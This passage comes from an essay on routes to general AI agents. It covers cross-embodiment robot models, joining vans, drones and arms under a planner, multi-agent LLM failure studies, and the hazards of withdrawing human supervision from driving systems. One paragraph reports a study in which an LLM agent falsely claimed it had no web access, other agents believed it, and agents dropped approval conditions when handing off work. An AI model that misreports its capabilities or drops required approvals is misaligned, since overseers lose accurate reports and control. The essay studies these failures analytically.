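|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 35.0 |
| Raw actions, mixed together | 36.1 | 51.3 |
| Actions from the camera's point of view | 48.0 | 77.5 |

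In simulation, raw mixing hurt performance. Giving each dataset its own output layer was worse still, at 33.0 per cent, and naming the robot in the instruction raised the score only to 38.2 per cent. On the real robot, however, raw mixing helped considerably. The real-robot tests allowed only a few demonstrations, so the model could learn little from the target robot itself, and even confusing data from elsewhere may have helped. The simulated results fit this explanation, since the raw-mixed model was ahead by 19.4 to 12.8 per cent early in its training on the target robot and fell behind later.

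The simulated scores were also unstable. The camera-based model dropped from 42.8 to 29.7 per cent between two checks and then rose to 48.0, so the six-point gap at the last check is weak evidence of harm on its own. The evidence for converting the actions is stronger, because that method did better in both settings, and by a large margin on the real robot.

World models have the same problem. Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions*, compared two ways of telling a world model what a robot is about to do. One version had a separate encoder for each body's recorded movements. The other learned a common code for actions from the images themselves:

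zₜ = I(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

x̂ₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, zₜ)

The network I takes two successive images, x, and summarises what changed between them as a code, z. The network F predicts the second image from the first image and the code. When a human hand and a robot gripper both move up and to the right, their codes should be similar, although their recorded movements look nothing alike. A third network has to recover the actual movement from z, which makes it less likely that the code simply describes the picture.

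The researchers trained both versions on human hands, a humanoid and a single arm. They then adapted them to a simulated robot with a different kind of hand, where each world model helped choose among 500 possible action sequences. The robot finished the task 22 per cent of the time with the common code and 15 per cent with separate encoders, compared with 18 per cent for a model with no earlier training on other bodies. Results varied by two to four points between runs, so the gap between 15 and 18 per cent is weak evidence. It is more convincing that, as Huang and colleagues increased the number of bodies from one to three, the version with the common code improved while the one with separate encoders got worse. The pattern was similar when they went from two bodies to three without increasing the total amount of data.

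Neither study included a vehicle, but the same problem should be worse for cars. Two robot arms both record positions in space, whereas a car records steering angles and pedal pressure. WorldGPT and the aligned directions used by Yang and colleagues are both based on treating every action as a change in the camera's view. This avoids some of the problem, but it can't remove physical limits. A drone can slide sideways to line up with a doorway, while a car has to back up and approach again to get the same change of view.

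The method also needs camera images, so it would not work with the instrument readings that conventional aircraft autopilots use. The experiments could include drones because drones carry cameras.

### What engineers must rebuild for each body

A model with useful knowledge from other machines still needs work before it can run on a new one. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai et al., 2026) surveys that work and defines the embodiment gap as the distance between what robots can share and what a particular robot needs in order to act. The survey covers robots that handle objects, but most of its categories have equivalents in cars and aircraft.

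Some of the work is matching plans to what the machine can do. A language model can propose wiping the table, but a robot without a wiping skill can't do it. Engineers also have to match the model's commands to the machine's controls. Two robots told to move 2 centimetres forward can press on an object with different force because their controllers respond differently. Likewise, a steering command that suits a small car would take a loaded van on a different path.

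Knowledge about physical contact is harder to transfer. A model can't predict how much a cup will slip in a robot's hand from the hand's shape alone. Touch sensors help, but the same reading can mean something different when the sensor is in another place. A model can learn little about contact from driving, because good drivers avoid hitting things.

Safe stopping and recovery have received the least attention. Domae and colleagues classified 21 systems and groups of methods by where the main remaining work lay, and placed none of them under safe stopping and recovery. They take this to mean that researchers have barely begun. The classification involves judgement, since the three people who did it all agreed on only 10 of the 21. But a second check also supports their conclusion. For seven of nine groups of methods, published material didn't show how often people had stepped in or how often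 the robot had recovered by itself.

Fallback, or reaching a safe state when something goes wrong, is one of the things a driverless car does best, but it may be one of the hardest to transfer, which is a difficulty for the extension view. A car in trouble can usually pull over. A drone has to find somewhere to land, and a humanoid halfway up a staircase with a pan of hot oil can't safely stop at all. The idea of reaching a safe state carries over, but engineers have to work out and test what that state is for each body.

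Domae and colleagues propose plotting a system's success against the amount of work done on the new robot, such as the number of demonstrations it needed. The model OpenVLA took between 10 and 150 demonstrations to adapt, while RoboCat took between 100 and 1,000. The same plot would be a good test of XPENG's promise that a new body needs only a little data. If a humanoid that starts from a driving model needs 50 demonstrations to reach a given standard, and one that starts from an equally large model without driving data needs 500, training on driving data has saved 450 demonstrations.

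### What carries over, and what the tests leave out

These systems most successfully share knowledge of how space looks and changes, including how to recognise surfaces and obstacles, judge where the camera is relative to a goal, and predict the next image after a movement. Several of the tests support this for robots that resemble each other, and Yang and colleagues' results support it for mobile robots and arms. The evidence that cars contribute is much weaker. It consists of a seven-point gain that could be chance and a small improvement in Xiaomi's household scores. Performance clearly fell when a model learned from driving alone or an arm learned from an off-road vehicle.

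Better methods may change this. Yang and colleagues used a network with 186 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and in their tests larger networks benefited more from mixed data. Car data made up only about a tenth of their mixture. Neither their experiment nor Xiaomi's used anywhere near a whole fleet's recordings, so neither rules out transfer from driving at a much larger scale. A company with such a fleet could test this by training its robot with and without the car data, and could publish both results.

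The with-and-without comparisons also stay close to the physical world, which is a more serious gap for a question about general agents. Xiaomi's comparison scored its models on household and driving benchmarks, and the others measured robots that reach, grasp or travel. Xiaomi's task planning score comes closest to an exception, since choosing the next step of a recipe takes no movement. Adding driving data to household data raised that score, but training on driving data alone lowered it slightly.

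Many of the tasks people would give a general agent involve no movement, such as comparing two contracts or finding an error in a budget. It isn't obvious why practice at merging onto a motorway would help with either. A supporter could answer that driving teaches cause and effect, or patience with other people's mistakes, and that these are useful everywhere. Engineers could test this claim about transfer in the same way as the others. They could give one copy of a broad model extra driving data and another copy the same amount of extra general video, then compare how well the two handle contracts and budgets. Tesla's computer-operating "digital Optimus" would suit this experiment.

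## Whether joined parts can plan and pursue new goals

When systems are joined, each keeps its own skill, so skill at driving doesn't need to transfer to other jobs. The harder question is whether the joined systems can work out what to do. Suppose a van with a driving system, a drone with an autopilot, and a robot arm that rides in the van are connected, and someone sends them this message: "Please fetch Amina's parcel from the repair shop and give it to her before she goes out." Amina lives across the city, on the far side of a river. The van can carry the parcel to the near bank, and the drone can fly it across.

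### What the van, the drone and the arm leave out

The driving system accepts an address, the autopilot accepts coordinates and a height, and the arm accepts the position of an object to grip. The message contains none of these, so something has to work out which repair shop the sender means, which parcel on the counter is Amina's, and when she is likely to go out. That same something also has to understand that "give it to her" rules out leaving the parcel by the door.

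The four stages must also happen in the right order. The arm loads the van, the van drives to the river, the arm moves the parcel to the drone, and the drone flies. Only one of the 24 possible orders works. The driving system has no information about the parcel, so it would set off empty if it received the address before the arm had loaded the van. Something should also check the parcel's weight at the shop, because the drive is wasted if the drone can't lift it.

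While the van is on its way, Amina goes to her sister's flat. The van still parks in its assigned place and the drone hovers over its assigned roof, so the error r − y in each control loop is zero, and none of the three controllers detects that the target is now wrong.

The machines would also have to decide when to stop. The autopilot may have a rule for turning back when the battery runs low, but that rule ends the flight without specifying what to do with the parcel. If nobody answers at the sister's flat, the machines could wait, try again in the evening, ask a neighbour or return to the shop. The best choice depends on what is in the parcel and how badly Amina needs it.

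Engineers could write a program that looks up the address, runs the four stages in order and phones the recipient if nobody appears. A delivery company would probably do that, and it would work well. But the engineers would have done the planning in advance, for one kind of goal. If the next request is to return the parcel and get a refund, the program has no step for negotiating with the shop.

### Links and failures

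Even with a good plan, the machines have to exchange information. If every system has a direct link to every other, n systems need n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 3 for the van, drone and arm, 10 for five systems and 190 for twenty. If each system instead links only to a central orchestrator, n systems need n links. The parcel example still needs 3, but twenty systems need 20 instead of 190.

The systems also have to use the same meaning for each message. "Arrived" might mean that the van has reached the street or that it has parked and the arm can start. An orchestrator does this work in one place, but it has to interpret every system's messages correctly, and everything stops if it fails.

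Long jobs also multiply small risks. If a job has twenty steps, each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one job in five would fail, although every step is quite reliable. Checking and recovery change this a great deal. Suppose a check catches a share c of failures, and the system then gets one more attempt at the step. The reliability of each step rises from p to

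p′ = p + (1 − p) · c · p

| Share of failures caught | Chance that all twenty steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Half | 90% |
| Nine in ten | 98% |
| All | 99.8% |

Detecting a failure doesn't help if the step can't be retried, as when the drone drops the parcel in the river. If two of the twenty steps are like this, a check that catches nine failures in ten gives a 96 per cent chance of completing the task instead of 98. Retries also help less when failures share a cause, since a drone that turned back because of fog will probably meet the same fog ten minutes later.

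Another remedy is to have several copies do the same step. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes this for language-model systems, using redundancy and consensus instead of better individual agents to achieve reliability. If three independent copies each get a step right 99 per cent of the time, a majority is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the twenty-step job succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time. However, voting does not catch errors that the copies share, such as when all three read the same out-of-date address. It also suits decisions better than physical acts, because three copies cannot each drop the same parcel.

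The calculation leaves out deliveries that fail even though every step succeeds. The machines could complete all twenty steps perfectly and deliver to an empty flat. They could also get in each other's way. For example, the van could correctly move aside for an ambulance, and the drone could then correctly return to where the van had been. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise among controllers that each work as designed, so checking the components can't replace checking the whole system. Some part of the system needs information about the whole delivery.

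### Choosing among finished skills

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a precise way to describe a planner that uses skills without knowing how they work. They usually model a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and rewards. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended the idea of an action to include whole skills that run for a while, which they called options. Lecture notes by Josiah Hanna of the University of Wisconsin–Madison define an option by three parts:

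o = (I, π, β)

I is the set of states in which the option can start, π is the policy it follows, and β gives the probability that it ends at each state it reaches. For the van's trip to the river, I contains the states in which the parcel is on board and the roads are inside the operational design domain. π is the driving network. β is 1 when the van has parked at the river or can't continue, and 0 otherwise.

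Options take different lengths of time, so the planner has to count a late reward for less than an early one. It values an option o in state s by averaging over what might happen:

Q(s, o) = Σ p(s′, r, t | s, o) · [r + γᵗ V(s′)]

Here s′ is the state in which the option ends, t is how long the option took, r is the reward along the way, V(s′) is the value of carrying on from s′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose the van is at the river, a delivered parcel is worth 1, and γ is 0.98 per minute. Driving round by the bridge takes 30 minutes and always works. Flying takes 10 minutes and works 80 per cent of the time. When it fails, the drone returns after 20 minutes and the van then has to drive round, taking 50 minutes in total.

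Drive: 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

Fly: 0.8 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.73

The planner should choose the drone. If wind cut the drone's chance of success below about 40 per cent, the planner should choose the van instead. It makes the right choice without any information about rotors or steering, which is a point in favour of joining specialised systems.

Someone still has to supply the other parts of the formula, which are the states, the probabilities, the durations and the reward. The drone's maker can provide flying times in different winds, but not the chance that Amina is at home. The method also assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If Amina's whereabouts are part of the state, the planner can call off the flight when she leaves, but none of the three machines can sense where she is.

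### Combining goals with logic

Taking on a new goal requires more than choosing between known options. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) came closer to this in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, where they proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that has learned a few tasks can do any combination of them formed with "and", "or" and "not" without further training.

Their small example is a grid with four rooms. The agent learns one task that rewards it for reaching either top room, and another that rewards it for reaching either left room. Each task gives a room the value 1 if it rewards reaching that room and 0 if it doesn't. For each room, "or" takes the larger of the two tasks' values, "and" takes the smaller, and "not" swaps a task's 1s and 0s.

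| Task | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (learned) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left (learned) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Top and left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top or left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One but not both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Combining the rewards is easy, but the agent also has to know how to act. An ordinary value function measures only how good the agent's position is relative to the nearest rewarded room. If the nearest top room is on the right, this doesn't help the agent find the top left. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore had the agent learn an extended value, Q̄(s, g, a), the value of taking action a in state s while heading for goal g. A large penalty for ending at any other goal keeps the goals separate. Taking the larger or smaller of the tasks' values then gives the best behaviour for the combined task. K suitable base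 tasks give 2^(2^K) combinations, or 16 for two tasks and 256 for three.

These numbers overstate how much new ability the agent gains. In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) later proved that when the outcome of every action is certain, an agent needs to learn only two tasks, however many goals there are. Every goal is desirable in one task, and none is in the other. The agent handles a new task by looking up, for each goal, whether the task includes it. The 16 tasks in the example are the 16 possible selections from four rooms, and the agent already knew how to reach all four.

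Driving and flying also violate the proof's assumptions. Nangue Tasse and colleagues assume that all tasks share the same states, actions and effects of actions, but vans and drones have different controls, and only drones can fly. They also assume that every action has a predictable outcome, but traffic and wind make outcomes uncertain. Finally, they allow tasks to differ only in the reward for reaching a goal, so the proof doesn't cover "take the parcel there without shaking it", which changes the rewards along the way.

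The second of these conditions matters because, when outcomes are uncertain, the best behaviour may be different for every selection of goals, as Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show. For example, a van might be able to deliver to either of two depots, each of which may turn out to be full. Its best route may be a road between them that keeps both within reach, even though that road is not the best route to either. With twenty goals, there are more than a million possible selections, and each may require a different behaviour.

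The conditions may not need to be met perfectly, however. In further experiments, Nangue Tasse and colleagues broke several of them, including the condition that outcomes be certain, and the combined behaviour was still the best possible or very close to it. But they didn't join machines with different bodies, and the condition that the parcel team breaks most plainly is that the bodies be the same.

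The parcel job is also a sequence, which "and", "or" and "not" can't express. A later extension called Skill Machines, which Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe, adds operators such as "eventually" and "always". Someone could specify "eventually hold the parcel, and after that eventually be with the recipient, and always stay clear of the school". The system would carry out that instruction, or many others, without new training. This is probably the best formal case for joined skills, since the goal can be new. But goals can only use terms that engineers have already defined and connected to sensors, such as "hold the parcel" and "with the recipient", so a goal that involves a refund can't be specified until somebody defines "refund".

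### What a capable agent must have learned

A collection of driving aids and autopilots that could achieve a wide range of goals would need a model of how its environment responds to actions, as well as good controllers. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve sufficiently varied multi-step goals must have learned such a model, however it was built or trained.

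A goal in the theorem is a sequence of stages, or a choice between sequences, and its depth n is the number of stages in the longest one. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Then someone who can watch the agent respond to different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

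|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose P is the chance that the drone lands on the van at the first attempt. The agent chooses between two first moves. One commits it to making 100 attempts and succeeding at most k times, and the other commits it to succeeding more than k times. A competent agent usually has to pick the more likely outcome. If it switches from one move to the other when k is about 80, then P is about 0.8. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model.

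For P = 0.8 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 19 percentage points at a depth of 11 and within 6 points at a depth of 101. So an agent needs more accurate knowledge to pursue longer goals. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on an agent in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered a fairly accurate model from the agent even though it failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition.

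A second theorem in the same paper matters more for autopilots. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goal depends only on the immediate result of its next action can perform perfectly even if its behaviour contains no information about the probabilities in its environment, so it doesn't need a world model. Altitude hold is close to this case, since it corrects the present error and then measures again. A driving network that plans several seconds ahead needs to model more, but mostly how traffic moves.

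If the van, drone and arm together could meet varied goals, the first theorem would apply to them as one agent. The combined system would have to contain knowledge of how the whole delivery works, including that shops close and people move. The theorem allows this knowledge to be spread over several parts. But the short-horizon controllers don't need it, so their makers had no reason to include it. Joining the controllers lets them exchange messages but doesn't supply the missing knowledge. That has to come from a planner that learned it, a program in which engineers wrote it down, or a person.

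This counts against Brooks's hope of reaching advanced intelligence by adding layers that respond directly to the world. Richens and colleagues mention Brooks and conclude that a general agent must learn a world model. But their result shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. Having a world model also doesn't by itself make a system general, since an agent that is competent only at deliveries needs a model only of deliveries.

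The theorem also assumes an environment that the agent observes completely, whose rules never change, and in which every state can be reached from every other. A real delivery breaks all three assumptions, since Amina is out of sight, cities change, and a smashed parcel can't be restored. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumption of complete observation but keeps the other two. It also extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random, although the estimate is then less precise, and to agents that can meet far fewer kinds of goal.

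### Teams of language models

A large language model is the obvious candidate for a planner because it has learned a good deal about everyday matters such as shops, relatives and refunds. Researchers have tested many teams of language models that divide up a job. These tests show how well coordination works when every member can understand the request, though the teams don't drive or fly.

Teams of language-model agents often work badly. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,642 records of runs from seven popular frameworks for building such teams and found failure rates of 41 to 86.7 per cent. It identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor design of the system and its roles, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The way the parts fit together has its own effect on performance. With the same language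 model, clearer roles improved success by 9.4 per cent and better checking improved it by 15.6 per cent.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, giving each team the same tools and overall computing budget as a single agent. In one design an orchestrator assigned and checked the work, while in another the agents worked separately and a program just put their answers together. The last two columns show the change relative to one agent.

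| Task | One agent's success | Team with orchestrator | Agents working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Across all tasks and team designs, the average change was −0.3 per cent. Teams did better at financial analysis because agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. They did worse at crafting because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents and used up its budget on messages.

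Delivering a parcel is more like crafting a wall than analysing a company, because the stages depend on each other and news about Amina affects all the later ones. But one agent could do everything in Kim and colleagues' tasks, whereas the parcel needs a van, an arm and a drone. The results are therefore compatible with joining the machines, but they suggest that one planner should make all the decisions and use the machines as tools.

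Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This was their most robust result, though extra agents didn't always help below that threshold, as the command-line tasks show. The best models they tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Current models are stronger, so a single agent should now exceed the threshold on more tasks. However, each trial was limited to only about 4,800 tokens, and teams that could exchange more messages might do better.

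Reported errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate, from the records of each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many tasks failed. The share of failed tasks rose only from 53 per cent for one agent to 63 per cent for separate agents, and it hardly changed with an orchestrator.

In teams where an orchestrator or other agents checked the work, factual errors fell by 22.7 per cent on average. If a check caught only that share of failures in the twenty-step job, the job's chance of success would rise from 82 to about 86 per cent. A good check could raise it much further. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same weakness in a forecasting case, where agents worked one after another and the later ones gave a confident probability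 without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

Newer models still have this problem when they work for different owners, as the van and drone might. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had private documents and tools, and could reach the others only by message. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser was switched off, although it could have fetched pages another way. When an agent makes a false report like that, the others tend to accept it and stop trying.

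They also found that agents often had a full list of colleagues but contacted none of them, unless the instructions named the documents that a colleague held. An orchestrator that did the same might never request Amina's location from her phone. Agents also lost conditions when they passed work on, such as a maximum price or a need for approval. The instruction "give it to her" could easily become "deliver to this address" by the time it reaches the drone. Shekkizhar and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the results don't show how common these failures are in ordinary use.

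### Where the ability to take on new goals comes from

If a language model directed the van, drone and arm successfully, supporters of joining could point out that the collection did what no member could do alone. Sceptics could reply that the orchestrator was general before anyone connected it to a van. Replacing parts of the collection shows that the ability to take on new goals comes from the orchestrator. If a cyclist who takes instructions by phone replaced the three machines, the orchestrator could still get the parcel to Amina, follow her to her sister's flat and arrange the refund. The machines could only deliver parcels if the delivery company's program replaced the orchestrator.

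On the web research task, however, Kim and colleagues found that teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. Among the Anthropic models, strong workers even succeeded more often under a weak orchestrator (42 per cent) than under a strong one (32 per cent). So a team's performance doesn't depend only on its orchestrator. But even the weak orchestrators and workers were language models that could read any request. None of these experiments joined narrow parts, so none of them shows that generality can come from joining.

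In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2026) goes furthest in crediting coordination, arguing that language models mainly lack a layer that checks their reasoning, remembers earlier commitments and decides when to act, revise or refuse. Such a layer would help at the points where the parcel job goes wrong, such as Amina's move and the decision to give up. But Chang also says that the layer needs a broad model underneath to work with, and a driving system joined to an autopilot doesn't provide one.

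The case for joining would be stronger if engineers built the orchestrator itself from narrow parts, such as a scheduler, a route planner and a program for interpreting requests. Skill Machines are a step in that direction, because they carry out new instructions without a language model. To match the language model, they would have to handle requests whose terms nobody had defined for them. The parcel team needed help with that kind of request from the first message.

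## Whether human supervision can be withdrawn step by step

A general agent would work with little supervision, so at some point people would have to stop watching it. Engineers have tried to get there with cars in two ways. Tesla sells a system that a driver must supervise, and plans to improve it until the driver is unnecessary. Waymo designed its cars to drive with nobody at the wheel, starting in small areas and then expanding. Aircraft makers have been automating flight for more than a century, but airliners still have two pilots.

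### Jumping and flying

Chris Urmson, who led the Google project that became Waymo, argued against the gradual route in a 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*. He said that expecting driver assistance to turn into driverless cars was like expecting to fly one day by working hard at jumping.

One of Urmson's reasons was how drivers behaved. In 2013 Google lent self-driving test cars to about 100 employees from outside the project, gave them two hours of training and told them to keep paying attention. A camera filmed one of them reaching behind the seat for a laptop to charge a phone while the car travelled at 65 miles per hour. Urmson concluded that drivers become less reliable as the technology improves.

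His other reason was the number of decisions. An emergency braking system has to act about once every 100,000 miles, when a driver is about to crash. A self-driving system decides what to do about ten times a second, or 1,000 times a mile, which comes to 100 million decisions over the same distance. This is a good argument against expecting much from emergency braking. It is weaker against Tesla's present software, which steers and brakes continuously and so makes as many decisions as Waymo's, though Tesla, unlike Waymo, expects the customer to catch the bad ones.

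Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team for Tesla's Autopilot from 2017 to 2022, has described how long the gradual route takes. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called it a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine of reliability, 99 per cent is two nines, 99.9 per cent is three, and each additional nine takes about the same amount of work. If W is the work needed for one nine and w is the total work so far, the failure rate is

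f = 10^(−w/W)

Suppose each nine of reliability takes two years. After four years, a team would have a system that is 99 per cent reliable and rarely fails in demonstrations, but it would need another eight years to reach 99.9999 per cent. Karpathy thought his team had achieved two or three nines in about five years. He also recalled a faultless test ride in one of Google's cars around 2014, six years before the company opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix.

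The rule is an informal estimate from experience, and nobody has shown that the last nines of reliability take as much work as the first. It also applies to both companies, since Waymo and Tesla both need the nines. But it does imply that a system on the gradual route will spend years working well enough that its supervisor gets bored, while still needing supervision.

### The person who has to watch

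In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why it is hard for people to watch an automated system and take over when it fails. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators with this job. She cited studies showing that even highly motivated people lose effective attention after about half an hour if very little happens. Operators also lose skills they don't use, yet they need more skill than normal when they take over, because something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

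A simple calculation shows the effect on safety. If f is how often the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash, and m is the share of those mistakes that the driver fails to catch, then

crash rate = f × m

The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern that Bainbridge and Urmson describe.

| Dangerous mistakes by the software | Share the driver misses | Crashes with a driver watching | Crashes with nobody watching |
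|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 1% | 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 per 1,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 5% | 1 per 200,000 miles | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 30% | 1 per 333,000 miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |

The software becomes a hundred times better, but crashes become only about three times rarer, because the driver has stopped paying attention. Yet if the company removed even this inattentive driver at the stage in the last row, crashes would more than triple. We therefore can't judge how safe the software would be alone from a good safety record with supervision.

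Real drivers do seem to behave this way. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, 53 per cent of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise and 42 per cent of those who used Tesla's Autopilot were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Both are Level 2 systems, which require the driver's constant attention. In 2024 IIHS reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car issued 3,858 reminders to pay attention, or about one every three miles. The drivers learned how the reminders worked and did other things between them. The same year, IIHS rated the safeguards in 11 of 14 partial automation systems as poor.

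Crash investigations give similar evidence. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed a study of Autopilot in 2024. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to judge, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Many of these drivers therefore had time to react, but the study doesn't show how often drivers miss a hazard, because NHTSA looked only at crashes.

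Training and paying people to supervise a car doesn't reliably keep them attentive. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator, whose job was to supervise the car, had been looking at a phone.

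The names of these systems can make the problem worse. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Germany's transport ministry objected to "Full Self-Driving" because the driver remains fully responsible, and that Tesla now sells the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving". A more accurate name may correct buyers' expectations, but it won't keep drivers alert on a long, empty motorway.

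### How many miles are enough

A company that wants to remove the driver needs evidence that its software is safe alone. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Call this F, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. A fleet with exactly that death rate has a (1 − F)ⁿ chance of covering n miles without a death. To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet with a clean record is at least as safe as human drivers, we need that chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

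(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover this distance, and they would have to do it without a death. By the same method, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles, and one with two deaths needs 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent takes about 8.8 billion miles, because the relative uncertainty in a count of k deaths is roughly 1.96/√k, so the fleet has to drive far enough for about 96 deaths.

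The calculation assumes that nothing changes during the test, but companies often update their software and move into new cities. If an update makes the car less safe, the miles driven before it will make the car look safer than it is. The American average is also an imperfect comparison for a taxi, because it includes drunk drivers, old cars and fast rural roads.

Supervised miles can't by themselves establish that a car is safe alone, since the driver may have prevented some deaths. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with its software, but to use those miles as evidence, engineers would have to decide for every takeover whether a crash would have followed.

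Counting injuries is a quicker test than counting deaths. Injuries are much more common, so Kalra and Paddock's method requires only 3.9 million miles without one. A fleet that has had some injuries can still compare its rate with that of human drivers. The comparison doesn't directly establish the risk of death, but a fleet with far fewer serious injuries is unlikely to cause more deaths, because its crashes would have to be unusually deadly.

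### Two driverless fleets in late 2026

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. But its record doesn't pass their test, because people have died in crashes that involved its cars. In one of these crashes, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. The Waymo was not to blame, but the human death rate also includes people killed in stationary cars.

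The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo estimates that, in the cities it covers, human drivers would have been in about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance. Its cars were in three, 95 per cent fewer. Crashes with any injury were 82 per cent less common. Waymo did these calculations itself and had to correct for crashes that people don't report to the police.

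IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a separate analysis with a similar result. Researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. They had 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Deciding what an ordinary driver would report takes judgement, but the two estimates for injuries nearly match, which is reassuring.

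Both comparisons apply only where Waymo drives. Quartz notes that the cars in the safety data stayed on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped, and the figures Waymo uses for human drivers leave out freeways. In 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months and went back to them gradually from the end of July (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). An operator that finds a problem can shrink the operational design domain again, which is harder for a carmaker that has promised customers they can go anywhere.

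Waymo has grown quickly within those limits. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September, while Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, counted 15. Stumpf put the fleet at about 4,000 cars, which give more than half a million paid rides a week.

People still help these cars, and far more often than the once in 10,000 miles assumed in an earlier illustration. Hubbard's figures for California show 161,824 stops for remote assistance over 33.3 million miles between July and September 2026, or one every 206 miles. A stop isn't a near miss, and some of the cars might have found their own way out. Even so, Waymo's cars were in a serious-injury crash only about once every 90 million miles, so they are much better at staying safe than at finishing every trip without help.

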